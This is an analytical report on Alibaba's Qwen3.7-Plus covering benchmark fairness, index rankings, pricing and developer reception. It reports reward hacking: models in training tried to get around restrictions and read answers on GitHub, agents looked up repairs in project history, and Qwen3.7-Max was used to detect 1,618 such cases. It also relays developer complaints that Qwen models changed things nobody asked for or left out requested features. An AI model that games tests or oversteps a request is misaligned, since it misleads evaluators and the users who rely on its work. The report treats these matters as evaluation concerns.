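Most of the evidence on languages other than English comes from Alibaba. The digest of the company's developer post describes steady results for Plus on the translation test WMT24++ and on PolyMath, a test of mathematics problems in many languages. Alibaba Cloud reported a WMT24++ score of 85.8 for Max in May, averaged over 55 languages, with translations graded by another model, XCOMET-XXL. None of this suggests a lag, but Alibaba's description of Plus as steady is weaker evidence than an outside comparison with Opus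 4.6 or GPT-5.4 would be.

### Why might it fall behind on the hardest problems?

Small errors compound over a long chain of reasoning, as they do over a long desktop task. If Plus got each step right 98% of the time and Max 99%, their success rates would be about 90% and 95% on a five-step problem, but 24% and 49% on a 70-step one. Models can catch some of their mistakes, but compounding could still explain much of the pattern from HMMT to Apex, even if Plus has no special weakness at hard problems.

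Plus may be a smaller model than Max, which would help explain why it might be slightly less reliable and why its price is lower, but Alibaba hasn't published the size of either one. ApX labels Plus "dense", meaning that it uses all its weights for every token, but gives no source.

Measured by odds, Plus trails Max more on HMMT and Apex than on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Smaller models also tend to store fewer facts, but HMMT and Apex solutions depend less on obscure facts, so the pattern fits weaker reasoning better than missing knowledge. Both contest sets are too small to settle the question.

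Plus may also do less reasoning before it answers. For reasoning tests, Alibaba Cloud recommends telling Max that its effort is set to "xhigh" and asking it to check its assumptions and consider alternatives. A tester who leaves this out might get a lower score. The notes on Max don't give the number of tokens it used for each answer, so it's unclear whether Max beats Plus by reasoning better or for longer.

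Another possibility is that learning to process images and video left less capacity for mathematics. Alibaba's later version of Max could help test this because it accepts images, unlike the May version. If both versions scored the same on Apex under the same settings, image input would be an unlikely cause of Plus's deficit.

Alibaba's focus on agents could also have contributed. Plus improved sharply on planning and terminal tasks but not on GPQA Diamond, and Alibaba Cloud praised its coding, tool use and planning in the announcement without mentioning mathematics or science. However, Alibaba Cloud also describes extensive agent training for Max, which did much better on Apex. Training a model for agent tasks therefore doesn't have to make it worse at mathematics, though a company with a limited training budget may have to choose between the two.

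## How fair was Alibaba's comparison?

Alibaba was fairly even-handed toward most of the models it included, but it left out stronger ones. It listed rivals at high reasoning settings, and it published results from its own benchmarks in which Claude Opus 4.6 beat Qwen3.7-Plus. But by the time Plus went on sale, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 scored 9 to 12 points higher than Plus on three tests where Opus 4.6 was never more than about 3 points ahead.

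### Newer models already on sale

Opus 4.6 came out on February 5, 2026, almost four months before Plus. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, according to a blog post Simon Willison (2026) published that day. According to CodingFleet, GPT-5.5 came out on April 23 and Opus 4.8 on May 28, only four days before Plus.

The table compares Plus with the rivals Alibaba chose and with their successors. The scores for Opus 4.7 come from Anthropic, and CodingFleet collected those for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

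| Model | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-bench Pro (%) | MCP-Atlas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 77.7 | 57.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 57.3 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6 | 64.3 | 77.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 69.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 57.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6 | 58.6 | 75.3 |

The choice of Claude model matters most on the two coding tests. Opus 4.8 failed 11.4% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, about half as many as Plus. On SWE-bench Pro, Plus nearly tied Opus 4.6 but trailed Opus 4.7 by 6.7 points and Opus 4.8 by 11.6. The real gaps on SWE-bench Pro may be larger, because Alibaba tested Plus on a corrected version of it.

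Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 changes the coding result less, because the newer model scores only 0.9 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. On MCP-Atlas, though, Plus's 6-point lead over GPT-5.4 becomes a 2.1-point deficit against GPT-5.5.

At least two of the other rivals, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were still current. Moonshot AI didn't replace Kimi K2.6 until July, and Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* still used Gemini 3.1 Pro to represent Google that month.

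### Was there a good reason to use older rivals?

Alibaba had a good reason to leave out Opus 4.8. The released version of Plus is a snapshot from May 26, two days before Opus 4.8 came out. Digital Applied reports that the launch post has an internal date of May 21. Alibaba had probably finished most of its testing by then.

That doesn't explain why Alibaba left out Opus 4.7, which had been on sale for five weeks by May 21, or GPT-5.5, which had been on sale for four. Alibaba could have copied their makers' published scores, as it apparently did for Opus 4.6, instead of spending the time and money to run them through dozens of tests.

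An older rival can also provide a consistent basis for comparison. Alibaba used Opus 4.6 for Qwen3.7-Max in May, for Plus in June and for Qwen3.8-27B in August, so readers can compare how each did against the same model. But these comparisons don't show how close Qwen was to the best models on sale, which a buyer in June would have wanted to know.

Alibaba had done something similar in the spring. It officially launched Qwen3.6-Plus on April 2, eight weeks after Opus 4.6 came out, but *Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-Plus Beats Claude 4.5 Opus on Terminal Coding Benchmarks* reports a comparison with Opus 4.5. Alibaba can compare its models with newer rivals, as it did in its July report on Qwen-UI-Agent, which included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

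Alibaba's choice of older models wasn't unusual. Other companies used them too, including DeepSeek, which compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. That doesn't make Alibaba's comparison more useful, though.

### Reasoning settings and copied scores

Alibaba labeled GPT-5.4 "xhigh", Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro "Max", and Kimi K2.6 "Thinking", according to Digital Applied. These labels suggest Alibaba didn't weaken its rivals by limiting their reasoning.

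Alibaba ran Qwen3.7-Plus with reasoning off on ScreenSpot Pro and OSWorld-Verified. This may not have hurt its scores, since finding a button may require little reasoning. Alibaba could also have tested the model both ways and published the better result, but outsiders can't tell from the published scores whether it did.

Access to tools can matter as much as reasoning effort. In its August table, Qwen listed results with and without a code interpreter, which lets a model write and run short programs while it answers. On BabyVision, the interpreter raised Plus from 64.7% to 70.4% and the newer Qwen3.8-27B from 65.7% to 85.6%. Opus 4.6 scored 12.6% without an interpreter, so its score should be compared with Plus's 64.7%. Alibaba labeled the two settings clearly, so readers can tell which scores to compare.

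Alibaba seems to have copied many of its rivals' scores, as it almost certainly did on Terminal-Bench. Its figures for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, MCP-Atlas, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam all match Anthropic's to the decimal. Alibaba must have run its in-house tests itself, since no other company publishes scores on them.

Copying a rival's published score can help the rival, because a model's maker usually knows how to get the best from it. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic averaged 25 trials and sometimes adjusted the prompt, while Alibaba used its own simple harness. Anthropic's more careful setup may explain part of Plus's deficit. But on Terminal-Bench, Alibaba's generous time and hardware limits may have favored its own model.

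Qwen's August table may also have a GPT-5.5 score copied into the Opus 4.6 column. It lists Opus 4.6 at 78.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Terminus, but the Terminal-Bench team measured 63.8%. Build Fast with AI lists even the newer Opus 4.8 at only 74.6% on that version. CodingFleet lists GPT-5.5 at exactly 78.2%, though on version 2.0.

If the 78.2% is a mistake, Plus's 14.2-point deficit in the August table is wrong too. Alibaba's 64.0% for Plus would then be nearly equal to the Terminal-Bench team's 63.8% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6's 11-point lead in outside tests doesn't depend on the 78.2%.

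### What the empty cells hide

Alibaba Cloud says in its notes on Max that an empty cell means a score is "not yet available". Some gaps are unavoidable because a text-only model such as GLM-5.1 can't be tested on images. Other gaps matter more, since a model can lead a row just because a stronger rival has no score there.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seem to be missing from the text half of the June comparison. Digital Applied compares Plus with them on screen tests, but the only rivals it names on text tests are Chinese models, Opus 4.6 and other Qwen models. Their absence would explain why The Decoder reported that Plus led on terminal work even though OpenAI had published a higher score for GPT-5.4. Both models also beat Plus on GPQA Diamond. But leaving out GPT-5.4 didn't always make Plus look better, because Plus scored higher than GPT-5.4 on MCP-Atlas.

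The August table compares models on 25 tests but gives no score for Opus 4.6 on six of them. These include DeepSWE, where Plus scored only 14.2%, and Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks of which Plus passed 13.2% at the first attempt. Without scores for Opus 4.6, a reader can't tell whether these tests are hard for every model or Plus is weak at them.

### Benchmarks that Alibaba designed

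Alibaba chose the tasks, scoring and settings for its in-house tests, which makes them an obvious place for bias, but Plus still lost to Opus 4.6 on the two that have scores for both models. It scored 59.2% to Opus's 63.8% on QwenSWEBench, a software engineering test, and 65.1% to 68.2% on CoWorkBench, which has long tasks in fields such as law, medicine and finance.

Plus trailed by 4.6 points on QwenSWEBench and by 3.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, an outside test of similar skills, so the in-house test doesn't seem to have favored it. Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, did much better on QwenSWEBench, scoring 79.0%, 29.7 points more than Qwen3.6-27B. It gained almost as much, 28.9 points, on DeepSWE, which Alibaba didn't design. Its much smaller gain on SWE-bench Pro, 8.2 points, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Alibaba tuned the new model to its own test.

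**QwenClawBench** is public, so anyone can inspect and repeat it. It has 100 tasks in eight domains. Alibaba says the tasks reflect what real users ask of agents like OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. Software checks some tasks, Claude grades others, and the rest combine the two. For example, if software counts for 60% of a combined task's score and Claude for 40%, an agent that gets 90% from the software and 85% from Claude scores 88%.

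On the combined tasks, Claude's score counts only if the software score is at least 75%. An agent with 75% from the software and 95% from Claude gets 83% overall, but an agent with 74% from the software and the same score from Claude gets about 44%. This stops an agent from earning credit for a polished report on work it didn't do. But one failed check can cut a task's score almost in half, so small differences between models can look larger than they are.

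Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads the 12 models on the public list with 60.5%, according to Qwen. Alibaba reported 64.3% for Qwen3.7-Max in May and described it as close to Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 scored higher, Claude beat Qwen on Qwen's own benchmark, although using Claude as the judge may have helped Claude.

**QwenWebBench** isn't public. It tests whether a model can build things such as websites, games, animations and 3D scenes from requests in English or Chinese, according to LLM Stats' *QwenWebBench*. Alibaba converts a model judge's verdicts into ratings like those on Vision Arena. LLM Stats lists only one model, Qwen3.6-27B, with a rating of 1487, which means very little by itself because ratings are relative to the other models in the same comparison.

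The closest outside test is Code Arena, where people vote on web applications built by two unnamed models. In May, Qwen announced that Max was fourth there, on par with Opus 4.6. OpenClaw Eco's *Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max Ranks 2nd Globally on Code Arena, Beating GPT-5.5* put Max second, but in a ranking of companies. These results suggest that Max's apparent skill at building websites isn't just due to Alibaba's judge, but they don't show the same for Plus.

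**QwenVision2Code**, an in-house test, covers turning a picture into working code, which could mean rebuilding a web page from a design. A digest of Alibaba Cloud's developer post names Plus as a leader on it but gives no score. On Vision2Web, a test of visual web development that Qwen's notes don't mark as in-house, Plus scored 42.1%, below the 45.0% for Qwen3.6-27B, a small model from the spring. Plus's lead on the in-house test apparently didn't extend to Vision2Web, though the tasks may differ a lot.

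Alibaba's longest demonstration of Max was also an in-house test. Max spent about 35 hours optimizing a piece of code for a chip it hadn't seen in training, and made the code ten times faster. Under the same conditions, GLM-5.1 made it 7.3 times faster, Kimi K2.6 5.0 times and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 3.3 times. The published results include no Claude or GPT model, so they show only that Max beat three Chinese rivals on one task.

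### Did the choice of harness favor Qwen?

AgentScope, an open-source agent project from Alibaba, ran the same models on 150 tasks in three harnesses, including its own, QwenPaw. The table shows the scores of the models that also appear in Alibaba's comparisons.

| Model | Hermes (%) | OpenClaw (%) | QwenPaw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.4 | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 72.3 | 72.5 | 77.6 |
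| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1 | 76.9 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 71.4 | 73.6 | 76.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.7 | 69.3 | 68.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 76.7 |

Opus 4.6 led Max by 6.1 points in Hermes but by only 0.7 in QwenPaw. Opus 4.6 scored almost the same in both, so the gap was smaller in QwenPaw because Max scored higher there. Another Qwen model, a preview of Qwen3.6-Max, trailed Opus 4.6 by almost 10 points in Hermes but narrowly beat it in QwenPaw.

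AgentScope may have designed QwenPaw around how Qwen models work. But GLM-5.1, from another company, gained 9.9 points between the same two harnesses, so QwenPaw may give more help to models that need it. Either way, a developer could change a close result by publishing only one harness's scores.

InternLM's *WildClawBench*, an outside test with 60 tasks, deals with this problem with two rankings. The first compares models that were all run in OpenClaw, and the second compares results for the same model in four harnesses. Readers can then see how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

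### The corrected version of SWE-bench Pro

Some SWE-bench Pro tasks are faulty, for example because a test rejects a valid solution. Alibaba Cloud says it corrected these tasks and tested every model in its May comparison on the corrected version. That is much fairer than testing only its own model that way, because corrections tend to raise every model's score.

In June, Alibaba listed Opus 4.6 at 57.3%, which favored the rival model because Anthropic's own figure was 53.4%. Alibaba's August table used Anthropic's figure instead, so Plus's lead appeared to grow from 0.3 points to 4.2.

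Corrections can favor the company that makes them, even if it retests every model. Suppose two models are equally good, and faulty tests reject five correct repairs by each, on different tasks. If the first model's developer looks for faults only among its own model's failures, it will find only the five that hurt its model, which will gain five tasks while the rival gains none. Alibaba Cloud doesn't state in its notes how many tasks it corrected or how it found them, so outsiders can't rule this out.

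It's also unclear whether the 57.3% for Opus 4.6 came from a new run. DeepSeek listed the same score in its comparison. One company may have copied it from the other, or both may have taken it from a third source. If Alibaba copied a score from the original tasks, Opus 4.6 didn't benefit from the corrections, and a new run might have put it ahead of Plus.

It is also unclear which harness Alibaba used for Plus's own score, which was 57.6% in both June and August. According to the August notes, Alibaba used Claude Code, but the May notes for Max describe an internal harness. Alibaba may have used Claude Code for Plus all along, or it may have copied the June score into a table with different notes.

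### Gemini, Claude and GPT as judges

Alibaba used models from its rivals to grade several tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded MCP-Atlas, Claude 4.5 Sonnet graded VITA-Bench, GPT-4o graded Humanity's Last Exam and GPT-5.4 graded Vision2Web. This is better than having Qwen grade itself, because a model may give higher scores to answers written in a style like its own.

A Claude judge could therefore favor Opus 4.6 over Plus, while there is no obvious reason for a Gemini judge to favor either. But even with an outside judge, a developer can gain an advantage by using the same judge during training, because its model can learn what earns high scores, such as a confident summary at the end. Alibaba hasn't said whether it used any of these judges in training.

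A bigger problem arises when different judges grade the models. Suppose a model completes 75% of the tasks, and its judge wrongly rejects 4% of the good results and accepts 2% of the bad ones. The measured score is $0.75 \times 0.96 + 0.25 \times 0.02$, or 72.5%. An equally good rival with a perfect judge would score 75%. That 2.5-point gap is almost as large as the one between Plus and Opus 4.6 on MCP-Atlas, where Alibaba apparently copied Anthropic's figure.

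Judges matter less on Humanity's Last Exam, because most of its questions have a short, exact answer. The judge only has to decide whether the model's answer means the same as the official one, so it is less likely to make a mistake than when rating the design of a web page.

### Finding answers instead of working them out

The most obvious way for an agent to pass NL2Repo without doing the work is to download the original library. Alibaba blocked commands such as "pip install" and "git clone" from reaching it. This makes the scores more believable, but a model could still reproduce code that it saw in training.

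Alibaba also looked for this behavior while training the 3.7 series. The training rewarded models for completing software tasks, which can teach them to cheat. Over more than 80 hours, Alibaba had Qwen3.7-Max review records of the training attempts for signs of cheating, such as trying to get around restrictions and read the answer on GitHub. Max proposed detection rules, tested them against counterexamples and revised them. It added 13 rules and flagged 1,618 cases.

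The number shows that models in training did try to cheat, and that Alibaba could catch some of them. How common cheating was is unclear, because Alibaba Cloud doesn't give the total number of attempts. Out of 20,000 attempts, 1,618 would be about 8%, but out of a million it would be less than 0.2%. The count also leaves out any cheating that Max missed, and a Qwen model may miss the same tricks that other Qwen models find.

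Nor does it show that the published scores are too high. The flagged cases come from training, not from the final tests. If Alibaba withheld the reward in those cases, the finished model may cheat less than it would have otherwise. It could also have learned to cheat in ways that the rules don't catch. Checking would require the records of the final test runs.

Researchers describe two main problems with agent benchmarks. One is contamination, when a model has seen the test's problems or answers in training. Tests built from public software are especially vulnerable because the real repairs are on GitHub. The other is gaming, when the agent finds a shortcut during the test. For example, researchers have caught agents looking up a repair in a project's stored history. To make both problems less likely, some newer benchmarks draw their tasks from real users' sessions or hide the grading criteria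 from the agent.

Alibaba Cloud says that none of the environments in its agent tests appeared in Max's training. That addresses part of the problem, but a model may still have read a published fix without practicing in the test environment.

Even a little contamination could matter in a close comparison. A model that would normally solve 75% of the problems would score 77.5% if it had memorized the answers to a tenth of them. That 2.5-point gain is nearly as large as the gap between Plus and Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. But both models could have seen the same public repairs, so contamination would distort the comparison only if one had memorized more of them than the other.

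## How does the model rank overall, and what does it cost to use?

Qwen3.7-Plus ranked 11th in early June 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests into one score. It scored a few points below GPT-5.4 and slightly above DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1. Its list prices are about a thirteenth of Claude Opus 4.6's, but it uses many tokens, which offsets part of the saving. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, has list prices 10 to 12.5 times as high as Qwen3.7-Plus's, but it cost only 3.6 times as much per completed task.

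### How the index combines its tests

The index is a weighted average of test results, each put on a scale from 0 to 100. Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model under the same conditions. Version 4.0, in use when Plus came out, weighted four categories equally: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability.

Most tests produce a percentage, but a few produce a rating like those on Vision Arena. Artificial Analysis converts a rating $R$ using $(R - 500)/2000$, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%.

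The table shows the calculation for Plus on version 4.3, from September. The results come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) vs. Qwen3.7 Plus*.

| Test | What it covers | Result for Plus | Weight (%) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | Rating of 913 | 15 | 3.1 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office tasks | Rating of 886 | 10 | 1.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Work across business apps | 17% | 5 | 0.9 |
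| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal tasks | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 46% | 10 | 4.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 36% | 10 | 3.6 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 73% | 5 | 3.7 |
| GDP.pdf | Long professional documents | 12% | 10 | 1.2 |
| CritPt | Research physics | 9% | 10 | 0.9 |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | Two measures | 15 | about 6 |
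| **Total** | | | **100** | **26** |

Plus scores much lower on agent tasks than on SciCode, Humanity's Last Exam and AA-LCR, which the total doesn't show. It averages only 15 out of 100 on the first four tests, which are agent tasks and have 40% of the weight. It averages 47 on SciCode, Humanity's Last Exam and AA-LCR, which together have 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol averages 44 and 58 on the same two groups, so Plus trails it by about 29 points on the agent tasks and 11 on the other group. The agent scores are awkward for a model that Alibaba sells as an agent, although GPT-5.6 Sol came out a month later and costs far more.

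The index also leaves out much of what Plus does best. Its tests are mainly in English and text-based, and Artificial Analysis reports visual reasoning separately, so a high score for finding buttons on a screenshot doesn't raise Plus's index score.

### The scores in June, and why they fell

MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) records the version 4.0 ranking as of June 7. Artificial Analysis replaced that version nine days later. The table shows both versions and includes two newer American models for comparison.

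| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8 | – |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 56.6 | 46 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 53.3 | about 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5 | 44 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51.4 | – |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.0 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | 43 |

On version 4.0, Plus scored 3.3 points above its predecessor and 3.3 below Max. Alibaba claims that Plus's text performance approaches Max's, and this result fits that claim better than the contest mathematics results do. MEO Advisors ranks 85 models but doesn't include Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.6, so Plus's true place could have been as low as 13th.

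The nearest comparison with Opus 4.6 is on Artificial Analysis's separate coding index. LLMBase's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Qwen3.5 397B A17B (Reasoning)* lists Opus 4.6 at 48.1, and Design for Online listed Plus at 46.5 in June. If both figures come from the same version of the index, Opus 4.6 was slightly ahead, as it was on most of Alibaba's own coding tests.

Some lists give Plus a score of about 39, which most likely comes from version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. By September, on version 4.3, its score was down to 26 because Artificial Analysis had replaced easier tests with harder ones. The model hadn't changed, and Alibaba Cloud still describes the version on sale as equivalent to the May 26 snapshot.

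Qwen3.6-Plus scored 97.7% on the telephone-support part of tau2-bench, which version 4.0 used, but only 20.8% on the banking test that replaced it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 Plus*. The banking test has a weight of 14% in version 4.1, and at that weight the drop lowers the overall score by almost 11 points. The model did better on the new terminal test, scoring 61.4%, compared with 43.9% on the old one.

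In version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) also removed the instruction-following test IFBench because it had become too hard to tell the leading models apart. Plus had done well on both IFBench and the telephone-support test, so the changes could lower its score more than most other models' scores.

The new version therefore changed the order of the models as well as the scale. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trailed Plus by 1.8 points on version 4.0 but, if the figure of 39 is right, led it by about 5 on version 4.1. A June report that Plus had overtaken DeepSeek would have been out of date after about two weeks.

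None of this was unusual. When version 4.0 arrived in January, the top scores fell from 73 to about 50, VentureBeat reported. Artificial Analysis went further in one respect in September, doubling the weight on private test material to 40% to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the tests. Plus scored poorly on AA-Briefcase, one of the private tests, but that test is among the hardest, so the result isn't evidence that Alibaba had tuned the model to public tests.

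### Wrong answers and declined questions

AA-Omniscience tests models on factual questions and doesn't penalize them for declining to answer. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and ranges from −100 to 100. Plus scored 1, meaning it gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 21.

Artificial Analysis also calculates a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined:

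$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{declined questions}}$$

The rate excludes correct answers, so a model can lower it by declining more often. Qwen3.7-Max had a rate of 23%, which *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* attributes partly to the model declining more than half the questions. If it had answered 30 out of 100 questions correctly, got 16 wrong and declined 54, its rate would be 16/70, or 23%, and its headline score would be 14.

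Plus's headline score of 1 is consistent with very different rates of giving a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't produce the right one. If it got 25 of 100 questions right, got 24 wrong and declined 51, the rate would be 32%. If it got 40 right, got 39 wrong and declined 21, the rate would be about twice as high, at 65%. In both cases, Plus would be a risky source of obscure facts without a search tool.

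### What Alibaba charges

Most reports give the price of Plus as $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens. These are Alibaba's international list prices for requests of up to 256,000 input tokens. Above that, the prices triple to $1.20 and $4.80, according to CometAPI, which resells access to models.

An output price of $2.40 has also circulated, but it probably belongs to an older model, Qwen3.5-Plus. In Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*, that model's international input price is almost the same as Qwen3.7-Plus's, and its output price is $2.40, six times its input price.

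The higher rate applies to the whole request, not just the part above the limit. A request with 256,000 input tokens costs about 10 cents before any output, while one with 257,000 costs 31 cents. If an agent's harness resends a growing conversation at every step, its requests can exceed the limit partway through a job and be charged at triple the lower rate from then on.

Customers can also pay less in several ways. Alibaba's "Global" service costs about $0.28 and $1.10 per million input and output tokens, almost a third less than the international price. In Beijing, jobs that can wait for batch processing cost half as much. Alibaba charges as little as a tenth of the input price for text it has already processed and stored, so resending 200,000 stored tokens can cost 0.8 cents instead of 8. It has also offered a temporary 20% discount.

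The next table gives the cost of one million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens at list prices. The input price for Opus 4.6 comes from LLM Stats' *Claude Opus 4.6 vs Qwen3.7 Max* (2026).

| Model | Input price ($) | Output price ($) | Cost of the example ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus, requests up to 256,000 tokens | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, longer requests | 1.20 | 4.80 | 1.68 |
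| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.50 | 7.50 | 3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 7.50 |

Opus 4.6 costs 13 times as much as Plus if the input is split into requests of up to 256,000 tokens, but only about 4.5 times as much if each request is longer. Using the million-token context that Alibaba advertises therefore saves much less than the headline price suggests. Plus is still cheaper than its predecessor, whose output cost almost twice as much.

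### From the price of a token to the cost of a task

A price per token is useful only alongside the number of tokens a model needs. Artificial Analysis measures this by adding up what a model spends on the index's tasks and taking a weighted average. On version 4.3 it got these results:

| Measure, per task | Qwen3.7-Plus | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.33 | $1.18 |
| Output tokens | 36,000 | 20,000 |
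| Of which reasoning | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| Time spent writing | 10.3 minutes | 4.9 minutes |

GPT-5.6 Sol costs ten times as much as Qwen3.7-Plus for input and 12.5 times as much for output, but only 3.6 times as much per task. Plus produced 80% more output, but output accounts for only 6 of the 33 cents it cost per task. The other 27 cents went on input, compared with 78 cents for GPT-5.6 Sol. Since input for Plus is a tenth of the price, Plus processed roughly three and a half times as much of it, unless worse caching or the higher rate for long requests explains the difference.

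In the Opus 4.6 example, if Plus needed three times as many tokens for the same job, it would cost $1.68 against $7.50 for Opus. The same correction would therefore reduce its price advantage from 13 times to 4.5 times, which is still substantial. Plus would have to use more than 13 times as many tokens to cost more than Opus.

Plus looks less cheap next to its Chinese rivals. DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.04 per task on version 4.1, when Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.78. Willison (2026) put Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 at about ten times the cost of a smaller DeepSeek model, which implies roughly $0.28. Plus's $0.33 comes from a later version with longer tasks, so it isn't exactly comparable with these figures, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro was probably much cheaper to run.

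Cost per task also counts failed attempts as if they were finished work. Suppose one model costs $0.33 per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time, while another costs $1.18 and succeeds 60% of the time. If a user can retry until the job is done, the first model costs $1.10 per success and the second $1.97. But if a person has to check every attempt, at $2.50 in wages per check, the costs per success rise to $9.43 and $6.13. Plus therefore makes most sense where software can check the result or a mistake does little harm.

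### Later Qwen models

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max on August 3, nine weeks after Qwen3.7-Plus. By Alibaba's figures, it scored 93 on PaperBench, where a model has to reproduce the experiments in a research paper, up from 64.8 for the previous generation. It passed 27% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, up from 11.8%. On SWE-bench Pro it scored 67.7%, 1.5 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.3 points behind Claude Fable 5.

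Qwen3.8-Max scored 56 on the independent Artificial Analysis index, ten points more than Qwen3.7-Max and level with Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. Kimi K3 scored 57 and cost 25% less to run. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives Qwen3.8-Max a score of 58 instead, probably because Artificial Analysis changed the models it uses for grading on August 6, which raised scores slightly.

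The new model gets its results by taking more steps. On GDPval-AA, the index's set of office tasks, it took 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for Qwen3.7-Max. The harness resends the conversation at each step, so the input grew 15-fold. Alibaba kept the price per token in China the same, but a task could still cost far more because it uses more tokens.

The June scores were soon out of date. In August, Qwen3.8-27B, a small model, scored 52 on the index, compared with 46 for Qwen3.7-Max on nearly the same version of the index.

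Qwen4-Max followed in November. Alibaba claimed that it scored near the top of coding benchmarks and beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported. Alibaba kept the weights private, although it had released those of Qwen3.8-Max under a license with conditions for large commercial users, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. In mainland China, Qwen4-Max costs 10 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens, a sixth less than Qwen3.8-Max.

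The June comparison was already out of date as a guide to the best models on sale when Qwen3.7-Plus launched, and by August it no longer covered the best Qwen model either. Alibaba's price list now includes Qwen4-Max and a cheap Qwen3.8-Flash but no newer Plus model, so Qwen3.7-Plus is still the company's latest mid-range model.

### Did users like Qwen as much as the scores suggested?

The day after the August launch, the Chinese business site TMTPost published *千问迎战Kimi、DeepSeek，阿里的胜算在哪？*, an article about whether Qwen's reputation was keeping up with its test scores. The article describes mixed opinions of Qwen3.7-Max. Developers found the model good at reading code and proposing a plan, but complained that it then changed more than they had asked for, altered unrelated settings or ignored part of the request. One said that complex jobs seemed to go smoothly until a review found faults,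 which left more work than before.

These complaints are compatible with high scores. On a repair benchmark, an agent that makes ten needless changes still passes if none of them breaks a test, but a developer who has to read all ten will think less of the result. The article relies on a handful of developers who were talking about Max, so it is only indirect evidence about Plus.

Opinions of Qwen3.8-Max were better but still mixed. Before launch, Alibaba had called it possibly the strongest model after Claude Fable 5. One independent developer praised its progress on long and complex tasks but ranked it below Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 for coding. When the developer asked for an interactive website, Qwen3.8-Max left out the central dragging feature and displayed raw HTML tags on the page. The developer called it "a bit lazy" and said it needed very detailed instructions. According to TMTPost, the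 Qwen team kept adjusting the model in response to testers' feedback in the two weeks between the preview and the launch.
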